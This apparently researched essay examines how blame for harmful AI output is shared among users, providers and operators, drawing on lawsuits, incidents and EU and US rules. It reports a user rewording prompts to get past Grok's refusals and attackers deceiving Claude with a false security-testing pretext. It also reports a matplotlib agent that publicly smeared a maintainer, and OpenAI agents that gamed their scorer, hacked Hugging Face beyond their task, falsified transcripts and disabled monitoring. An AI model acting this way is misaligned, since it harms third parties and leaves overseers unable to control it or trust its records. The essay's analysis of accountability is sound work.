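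In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* anyway. A federal statute bars certain state-law suits over false statements that led people to buy shares. The judge agreed with Meta that if it had helped to write the false advertisements, as the plaintiffs said, the statute barred their suit. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid the statute by saying that Meta's statements weren't material to their decision to buy, but in that case the statements hadn't caused their loss. In July another judge reached the same conclusion about two similar suits, so neither judge decided how to divide the losses between Meta and the scammers.

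Section 230 could also help the user in version B, because it protects people who use online services as well as the companies that run them. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly defamatory article was immune. The user could argue that he had reposted the provider's sentence. A court might reject that argument, because he had asked for the sentence and presented it as his own. But the more clearly the transcript shows that the model invented the conviction, the stronger his argument becomes. If the user won, Brandt could recover only from the provider, which could point to its warnings as OpenAI did in *Walters*.

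### When the user keeps trying

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated about three million sexualised images between late December 2025 and early January 2026, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The social network X, where many people use Grok, said that anyone who made illegal content with the chatbot would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content.

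People who say Grok harmed them have sued xAI. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user* describes a claim in London's High Court by the Labour MP Jess Asato and a lawsuit by the city of Baltimore under consumer protection law. In California, a group of women have filed a proposed class action over sexual images of them. A federal judge there refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

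In July 2026 xAI filed its own lawsuit in Texas against a South Carolina man who also faces criminal charges. The Next Web calls it the first known case of an AI company suing a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false names and used Grok to make illegal sexual images, in breach of its terms of service. It also alleges that Grok refused his requests and that he kept submitting altered versions to get around the refusals. He hasn't responded publicly to the lawsuit.

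These allegations are much closer to the Munich court's idea of provoking an output than GEMA's 176 prompts were. GEMA entered the same words each time, while xAI says that this user changed his words because Grok had refused him. A user who has been refused knows that the company doesn't want to produce the output, so continuing is good evidence of his intent. He also can't easily claim that the model surprised him, unlike the user in version B.

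But the same prompts are also evidence about the safeguards. To use invented numbers, suppose a system blocks 95% of prohibited requests and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 times will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Rewording the request after each refusal would probably improve a user's odds of getting past the safeguard. If a company knows that some users will try 20 times, a safeguard that blocks 95% of harmful requests may not be good enough, and a court could find so under Szpunar's test. The provider can be to blame for a failed safeguard even when the user is entirely to blame for the request.

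In its complaint, xAI says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the US centre that collects reports of child exploitation, which led to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. These figures show that xAI detected many violations, but not how well its safeguards work. To judge that, a court would need to know how many prohibited requests succeeded, including the ones nobody noticed.

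Even if xAI wins its lawsuit, the ruling won't settle whether the company is liable to the people in the images. xAI is suing over a breach of its terms of service, an agreement between the company and its user. The women in California never agreed with xAI that the user would be responsible.

Minnesota has tried to avoid the argument about users by prohibiting companies from providing AI tools to people who create such images. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech. In September 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it while the case continues. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that the judge described the law as a direct response to the technology's harms. Under the law, the state wouldn't have to show that xAI contributed more to an image than the user did.

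### How each side can shape the record

The cases suggest that several kinds of evidence can shift responsibility towards the company or the user. The entry on persistence comes from xAI's complaint and the one on safeguards comes from Szpunar's opinion, so no court has yet adopted either.

| Evidence | Points towards the company | Points towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The prompt was simple and open-ended | The user provoked the output |
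| New content | The system added the harmful claim | The user supplied the claim |
| Persistence | A few attempts defeated the safeguard | The user reworded the request after refusals |
| Notice | The company ignored a complaint | The user kept the post up after learning it was false |
| Safeguards | They were missing or ineffective | They were credible and effective |

These categories are rough, and one prompt can fit both columns. For example, the user who told the chatbot only that "there have been rumours" about Brandt's shop wrote a simple prompt that left the details open, but he also supplied the suspicion. The chatbot added the conviction, though it grew out of what he had typed. If the chatbot had first replied that it couldn't confirm any rumours and he had asked again, lawyers could disagree over whether he had persisted after a refusal or asked an ordinary follow-up question.

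A complete transcript wouldn't end that disagreement. The Munich judges knew what GEMA had typed into Suno and how often, but they called the prompts simple even though Suno called them complex. The court also didn't say how many musical instructions GEMA could have added before Suno stopped being responsible for the outputs.

Claimants who do their own testing and know that simple prompts make the provider responsible will keep their prompts short and leave out musical details, even if they have to run them more often. This may show what an ordinary user could get by accident, and it isn't dishonest. But an output that appears once in 176 attempts is weak evidence of what ordinary users usually get, so the other 175 outputs should be in evidence too.

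Providers have a different advantage, because they decide when the model refuses. Suppose a provider makes its chatbot refuse the first request for any sentence about a named person but accept almost any rewording. This would protect very few people, but the logs would contain many users who had apparently ignored a refusal. A court should therefore ask how often refusals stop users before treating persistence as proof that the user took control.

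Users can split a planned request between two companies' chatbots so that each prompt looks simple and neither provider has a record of a refusal.

Notice is harder to distort because it doesn't depend on how the output was produced. The Munich publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter before they sued, and ASIS International reports that Google didn't correct the summaries. Brandt could send a dated letter to the user, the forum and the provider. If any of them kept repeating the accusation afterwards, she could show that they knew about her objection, even if she didn't know what anyone had typed. But the letter wouldn't help with customers who had stopped coming before she sent it.

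## What can be measured when an AI agent acts on its own?

In the court cases about chatbots and song generators, somebody typed a prompt and could look at the result before using it. An AI *agent* plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, so it can act before the user has reviewed anything. One instruction can start hours of work, and the output is a long series of actions that the user may never look at.

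### One instruction, 400 actions, three approvals

Suppose the owner of a rival bicycle shop tells an agent, "Get me some of Ida Brandt's customers." The agent works overnight and takes 400 actions, mostly opening web pages, reading reviews and redrafting text. It asks for approval three times: before opening an account on the neighbourhood forum, before replying to people looking for a repair shop, and before posting a comparison of the two shops. The owner taps "yes" each time, and the comparison includes the invented prison sentence.

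The harm depended on four choices. The owner picked Brandt as the target, approved the account and approved the comparison, and the agent made up the conviction.

| What is counted | Owner | Agent | Owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 (one instruction, three approvals) | 400 | 1% |
| Time | 2 minutes | 8 hours | 0.4% |
| Choices the harm depended on | 3 | 1 | 75% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the last row needs the most judgment. The agent also chose which pages to open and which adjectives to use, and the table leaves those choices out because different ones wouldn't have spared Brandt. Someone has to decide which choices to count, and the owner and the provider would argue mostly about that decision.

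An action count depends on how the software records actions, so it is less objective than it looks. A program that records every click and key press separately could count the same night's work as 40,000 actions, cutting the owner's share from 1% to 0.01%.

What an approval means also depends on what the owner saw. If he saw the whole comparison before tapping "yes", he chose to publish an accusation. If he saw only the words "Post comparison?", he approved a text he hadn't read, which is careless but not the same. A log that records the tap but not what was on the screen would look identical in both cases.

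### "You respond, dont ask me"

In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python code library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun had proposed a small speed improvement to the library, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. Willison (2026) recorded at the time that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

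The person who set up and ran the agent, its operator, later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who considered the apology half-hearted.

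The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to be "an asshole". Another line was "Don't stand down". None of the instructions was to attack anyone. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. That line best explains the attack, but it isn't clear whether a person wrote it, which dated copies of the file could have shown.

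Shambaugh gave his own odds for what had happened:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator directing or approving it
- 20% that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it
- 5% that a person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and pretended to be an agent

As evidence for the first possibility, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But nobody could verify the operator's account, and Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The operator might have sent the agent messages during those 59 hours. The operator's written denial is also unreliable evidence, because one line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

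Each provider's logs would record only part of the agent's activity, because the operator had switched among models from several companies so that no single company saw all of it.

If we count the operator's share of the decision to attack as 0 in the first case and 1 in the other two, Shambaugh's odds give an average of 0.25, which is wrong in all three cases. He doubts that the exact degree of autonomy matters much to the rest of us, since personalised attacks are now cheap to produce and hard to trace, however this one came about.

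Even if the operator's account is completely true, the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" was a decision to stop supervising. A score based on approvals would count that decision as a smaller contribution by the operator. If the owner of the rival bicycle shop had switched off the three approvals, his share of the actions would have fallen from 1% to about 0.25%, even though he would have been more careless.

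The operator's later actions are easier to judge. The agent reported the negative reactions to its post, and the operator told it to "act more professional" but kept it running for six days after the attack. Whoever thought of the attack, the operator knew about it by then and could have stopped the agent.

### Telling people from agents by the clock

Shambaugh, discussing whether a person might have written the post, cites an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. The forum attracted worldwide attention when agents there seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and declare hostility to humanity. The estimate comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), but it measures something narrower than Shambaugh describes.

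Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software that the matplotlib agent used. It wakes an agent at set intervals, usually of four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person can also prompt the agent to post at any moment. Li reasoned that regular gaps between posts suggest the agent is following its schedule, while irregular gaps suggest a person is prompting it. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

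CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the CoV, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is about 0.18. With gaps of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours, the average is still 4, but the CoV is about 1.17. Li classified authors with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

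By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li had to leave out the other 46,094 authors, or 82% of the total. So the 54.8% is a share of the more active accounts, not of all activity, and "human-influenced" doesn't mean that a person wrote the posts.

Nobody knows how often the method is wrong, because Li had no posts whose true origin was known. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of Moltbook agents, accepts that very regular posting points to automation but argues that irregular posting doesn't prove a human was involved. It lists other causes of irregular posting, such as a mention by another agent, a laptop shutting down or the user running out of paid computing. For example, if an agent posts exactly every four hours until its owner closes the laptop for a day, the gaps could be 4, 4, 4 and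 28 hours. Their CoV is about 1.04, so Li's method would classify the agent as human-influenced even though nobody had prompted it.

The opposite error is also possible. Li acknowledges that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals. An agent could also post on schedule for weeks while following a standing instruction to smear Brandt, in which case only the timing would be autonomous.

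Li tried to check the method using a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach. Every agent needed a new login when it returned. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm the method, reasoning that the accounts with people behind them came back first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains that scheduled agents resumed before the humans did. Both figures can be right because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. The test is weak because either order of return would pass it.

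This matters for Li's conclusion that people were behind most of the famous Moltbook posts. Li searched for the first post on each of six viral themes and checked how regularly its author posted. Three of those authors had posted irregularly, and none was clearly autonomous. This is reason to doubt the stories about spontaneous machine religions, but irregular timing is weak evidence about any one account. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, borrows the timing idea more cautiously, treating regularity only as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior".

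### Eighty to 90 per cent of what?

The best-known figure for an AI's share of a harmful operation comes from the company that made the AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), puts the AI's share at 80 to 90% of "all tactical work".

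The word "tactical" excludes much of what people did. They chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. They persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. They also decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic says that AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign", which sounds like a share of all the work. Anthropic also says there that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

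Anthropic inferred the share from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity. It doesn't publish a calculation or define a unit of work. In one of the report's two examples with times, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the human for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time is therefore between about 1% and 14%, depending on which ends of the ranges one combines. Anthropic estimates human involvement at 10 to 20% of "total effort", so it presumably counted something besides these minutes, but it doesn't explain what.

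Anthropic could also see only what the attackers did with Claude, not their meetings, their work with other tools or most of the effort that went into building the attack system. Counting that work would raise the human share, as would counting any time people spent checking results. Claude sometimes invented data and claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and Anthropic says the attackers had to validate all claimed results carefully. If people did much of that validation, they are unlikely to have spent only a few minutes on review, but Claude may have done some of it too.

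Outside experts were sceptical. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that attackers leave in a victim's systems (heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else (TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

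Beaumont's objection is the most relevant to measurement, because outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's findings. But indicators of compromise would mainly help confirm that the attacks happened. To check the 80 to 90% figure, someone would need the prompts, the times and an agreed way of counting. LeCun and Card question the company's motives, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

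Anthropic also had mixed incentives in publishing the 80 to 90% figure. It makes the user's share look small, whereas a provider in a lawsuit would normally want that share to look large. The figure advertises what the model can do, but it also draws attention to the company's failure to stop it. If a victim sued, Anthropic would have good reason to talk less about the figure and more about the people who chose the targets and lied to its model.

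The percentage doesn't make the attackers any less to blame, because they wanted the data and approved the theft.

### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face wasn't part of the test, and nobody had asked the agents to attack it. OpenAI didn't know the attack was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

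The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

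Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They began looking for ways to trick the program that scored their work. The attack grew out of this effort, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

The human share of the attack is zero by the methods used for the bicycle shop, because no person ordered, approved or carried out any of it. Dividing the work among the agents is also hard. One agent gave out about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. A count of each agent's own actions would miss most of this influence.

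The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible. METR could correct this estimate because it had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Few people harmed by an ordinary chatbot could expect to get similar records.

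But those records had a serious weakness. The agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scoring program would read them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. AI systems, as well as users and companies, can distort a production record, because a system trained to get a good score may falsify the record if that seems to improve the score.

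METR also had to work within limits. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR says no important redactions affected its conclusions except where noted. Three people had six days on site and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The main findings probably hold, given how much evidence there was, but exact counts of who did what deserve less confidence.

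### Foreseeable harm

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without trying to work out how much of the attack was human. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) adds that the state blames the company's decision to test models in a flawed way and without proper oversight. Bonta said he rejects "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

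This is one answer to the worry that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. Even if OpenAI couldn't predict this particular attack, it could have tested its agents more safely if it knew that they often escaped control.

The strength of that argument depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's still-unproven complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If many of those incidents happened before July and involved agents getting out of their test environments, the attack looks quite foreseeable. They are much weaker evidence of that if most were minor or happened later.

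Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But it is an awkward defence against a claim of foreseeability, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

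A complete action log would show what the agents did, in what order and on whose instructions. It could also show whether an alert went off and whether anyone opened it. That is useful evidence of who was careless, but the log wouldn't show whether OpenAI should have isolated the agents better, or whether a manager had read about an earlier escape and decided to go ahead with the test. Brandt would have the same problem with the rival shop's agent. Its log could prove that the owner approved the comparison, but a court would still have to decide whether the owner should have read it first.

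The logs may also be missing when they are most needed. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's finding, announced in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

California's case does require counting violations. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every proven violation of its unfair competition law. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 attacking agents. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders to make OpenAI change its practices, which could cost the company far more.

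## Can accountability be assigned without measuring contribution?

California's case against OpenAI doesn't depend on how much of the attack on Hugging Face was human. Many other rules don't depend on the human share either. They hold someone accountable for an output because of their role, such as publishing, selling or signing it. Under such a rule, a court dealing with the post about Brandt would need to know who posted the sentence, which is usually much easier to find out than who came up with the conviction.

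### Two grades of AI content

The EU first tried grading AI content. Article 50 of its AI Act requires labels on some AI-made material, and the EU's AI Office had six independent experts draft a voluntary code to help companies comply. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content came from an AI system without any authentic human-made material. "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI material, and the AI's part had to affect something important, such as the meaning or the facts. The examples of assistance ranged from replacing a face to removing background noise so that an interviewee seems to be somewhere else.

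This scheme could have distinguished the two versions of the post about Brandt. Version A would count as AI-assisted, because the draft listed AI rewriting of human text as an example. Version B would be fully AI-generated, because the draft treated content made from prompts as containing no human material.

But the user in version A also typed his accusation into a chatbot, so his words were both a draft and a prompt. The experts gave no test for telling a draft from a prompt. The user who typed only that "there have been rumours" about the shop would be even harder to classify. The AI-assisted category was also very wide, since it could include an article in which a model had rewritten one important sentence and an article in which a person had written only one sentence.

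The categories lasted about three months. The European Commission announced on 5 March, in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), that the experts had "completely removed" them. It described the new draft as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome overall, but gave no reason for dropping the categories in particular. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) added that they had made anything beyond the Act's requirements voluntary. That could explain the change, since the Act requires the same label whether AI generated or manipulated a text.

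AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* offers a less charitable explanation, that the drafters removed the boundary because they couldn't write a definition that worked. Nothing in the official documents confirms this. The trouble with version A suggests that the boundary was hard to define, but the drafters could still have dropped the categories for the reasons they gave.

The distinction partly survived in the final version of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 10 June 2026), which includes three free icons: a plain "AI", one that adds "generated" and one that adds "modified". Publishers can use the plain icon, or their own equivalent, without grading AI's contribution. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) therefore describes the final Code as making no distinction between assisted and fully generated content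 for marking purposes. But a publisher who chooses a more specific icon has to make much the same decision as before. The law firm Philip Lee explains that the "generated" icon is for content with no human-made elements or editorial control "apart from prompting".

The experts kept the wording because, in tests, people in several EU countries found icons with an explicit word such as "modified" clearer and easier to notice. The tests are good evidence about readers, but they don't show whether two publishers with the same article would choose the same icon.

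### Review it or label it

For text, the Act relies mainly on a different rule, in Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires a *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. The deployer doesn't need a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

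Suppose the local newspaper prints the sentence about Brandt. The European Commission (2026) counts the administration of justice as a matter of public interest and says that local matters can qualify, so a report that a shopkeeper went to prison probably would. In both versions A and B, the newspaper can then either review the sentence and take responsibility for it or label it. The rule doesn't cover a chatbot's answer to one customer, because the Commission doesn't regard text as published if only the person prompting can see it.

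The Commission sets a fairly high standard for review. One or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. Anyone properly reviewing the sentence about Brandt would have looked for a conviction and found none.

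The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change, however small, after the editor has approved the text. If the reporter who asked a model to fix her commas did so after her editor's approval, the newspaper lost the exception because the model added a false conviction, even though nearly every word was hers. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the Commission's draft guidelines generally left out ordinary spelling and grammar correction. The reporter would have thought she had asked only for that, and could have discovered the added conviction only by rereading the article.

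A person or company with editorial responsibility must bear final legal responsibility for publishing the text. The Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find, so Brandt would know where to complain. She would still have to prove her case under national law. The Code also says that a label doesn't excuse a publisher from other laws, so the newspaper couldn't defend a libel by showing that it had put an "AI" icon above it.

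Under Article 50(4), a newspaper that reviews its AI text has to name someone who is responsible. A newspaper that skips the review has to label the text, but the rule doesn't require it to name anyone. Oddly, this gives the less careful newspaper the lighter duty to identify itself, though it is still the publisher and other laws may require it to name someone.

### Would a token review pass?

A token review doesn't meet the Commission's standard. Under the guidelines, spell-checking and automated review aren't enough, and neither is an editorial policy that exists only on paper or approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance. One of the Commission's examples of inadequate review is a website where a second AI system edits the articles and a person gives them a quick grammar check.

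Catching a token review is harder. The first draft of the Code would have made publishers record the date of each review and the version they had approved. Under the final Code, they should name the responsible person and describe their staff and procedures, but they don't have to document individual reviews. Media companies that follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

The missing record could have exposed the worst cases, though it wouldn't have proved that anyone had read an article carefully. Suppose a website's only editor approves 480 articles of 800 words in a day. Reading all 384,000 words once, at 240 words a minute, would take almost 27 hours, without checking any facts. Dates and version names would be enough to show that the editor couldn't have reviewed every article. Without them, an authority would have to compare the number of published articles with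 the number of staff. That could still reveal the problem at a website like this, but it couldn't reveal an editor who skips one article in ten.

Publishers have a reason to claim a review they didn't carry out, because readers tend to trust work less when its author discloses using AI. Fines discourage such false claims. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

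Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate in July 2026. Authorities will therefore focus on whether companies that signed it follow it, though signing doesn't prove that they comply. Garina expects some legal uncertainty to last until authorities decide real cases.

### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

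If Brandt sued in California, AB 316 would bar both the user and the provider in version B from arguing in their defense that the chatbot had acted on its own. But it wouldn't make either of them liable. Brandt would still have to prove everything that defamation law requires, and the statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The provider could use many of the same facts that support the forbidden argument to argue that nobody could have foreseen this accusation, so the statute is probably most useful against a defendant who has no other defense.

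Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 is narrower. It bars a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws from defending itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. If a shop's chatbot promises customers a guarantee that doesn't exist, the shop is responsible as if an employee had made the promise, and nobody has to measure how much of it came from the shop's instructions and how much from the model.

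Under the same Utah law, a person can also be guilty of a criminal offence if they commit it with the help of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause the AI to commit it. The rule applies whether the person or the AI did the work, but the person's intent still matters.

### Liability for a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further by making manufacturers pay without proof that they were careless. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

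Suppose an electric bicycle's AI software misjudges a bend and cuts the brakes, and the rider breaks an arm. The bicycle's manufacturer is liable for the defect even if it bought the software from another company, and the software company can be liable too. Neither can reduce what it owes the rider by pointing out that someone else also contributed. If both are liable, the rider can collect the full amount from either.

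Brandt would normally owe nothing, because she only sold the bicycle. But if no manufacturer or importer in the EU can be found, the rider can ask her to identify one or to name her own supplier, and she becomes liable if she does neither within a month. The directive thus gives each business in the supply chain a strong reason to know who supplied it.

It also reduces the problem of secret logs, because a missing log counts against the manufacturer that should have kept it. A rider with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can make a similar presumption when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

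The directive wouldn't help with the false accusation, though, because it doesn't cover a damaged reputation or lost customers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, with some exceptions for things people use only for work. Its preamble also says that information isn't a product, so people could dispute whether the directive applies even when somebody is hurt after following a chatbot's bad advice.

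### Signing for invented cases

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that its legal arguments are justified, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. This rule long predates chatbots. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist has failed to make a reasonable inquiry, whether the citation came from a chatbot, a trainee or the lawyer's own memory.

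By December 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 700 court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI. Many involved people without a lawyer. The database can include only inventions that someone noticed. The best-known early penalty was $5,000, in the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, and some later penalties were higher.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. He said he had written the drafts himself, had ChatGPT improve them, and used other AI tools to look for errors. He hadn't read the result before filing it. His own contribution was apparently large, but the court still held him responsible, saying that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, wherever it came from.

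The judges also refused to award the other side its legal costs, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the false quotations either. So the court considered both sides' failure to check the quotations, but it didn't calculate how much of the brief ChatGPT had written.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI had been used. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, found that the lawyers' collective conduct was equivalent to bad faith. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer.

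A record of who typed what would have shown that the first firm introduced the false citations. But the second firm could have caught the errors by looking up the cases, and the special master held both firms responsible. These penalties haven't stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. We can't tell from the number of decisions whether the rule is failing, though, without knowing how many lawyers use AI and check its work.

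### Code and theorems

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has required a similar signature since 2004. Everyone who submits code must add a line beginning "Signed-off-by", which certifies that they have the right to contribute it. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding that line. The human who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it.

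Under the guidance, developers should also add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and its version. The line doesn't include the AI's percentage share of the work. It is meant to help the project track how developers use AI. A developer who leaves it out is just as responsible for a bug. Claiming that the AI wrote most of the code doesn't shift any blame, so developers have one less reason to lie. They might still hide the AI's contribution to impress colleagues.

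Signing shows that a person accepted responsibility, but not that they understood what they signed. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test understanding more directly. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and show the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

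This avoids dividing a proof between a person and a model by percentage. It is easier to judge whether the person can explain the key step.

An author can still pass this test by rehearsing a video script that a model wrote, without being able to answer a question about it. A live discussion would be harder to fake, but it would take far more of the reviewers' time. The conference listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their papers. Live questioning is more practical there because a committee interviews only a few people.

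Testing understanding works for a proof because someone who understands it has a good chance of noticing a mistake. It would be much less useful for the post about Brandt, because the user in version B already understood the sentence and needed to check whether it was true.

### A title without control

Rules based on roles can be unfair to people who have the role but little power. For example, an employee who has to approve 400 chatbot posts an hour could be the named reviewer of every one, and would take the blame for a workload the employer chose.

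One reply is that the rule can hold the employer accountable. The EU lets a company hold editorial responsibility, and in American federal courts a law firm normally shares responsibility when one of its lawyers breaks the rules on signing court filings. The Commission's definition of editorial control also requires the authority to change or reject a text, which an employee under pressure to approve everything may not have in practice.

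This reply works when the law applies to the company as well as the person, but it is weaker for professional rules that apply only to individuals. A volunteer who submits AI-assisted code to Linux takes full responsibility for it, even if their manager insisted on the tool and the deadline. But the volunteer can at least refuse to sign, which is a form of control that a chatbot user doesn't have over the chatbot's hidden instructions.

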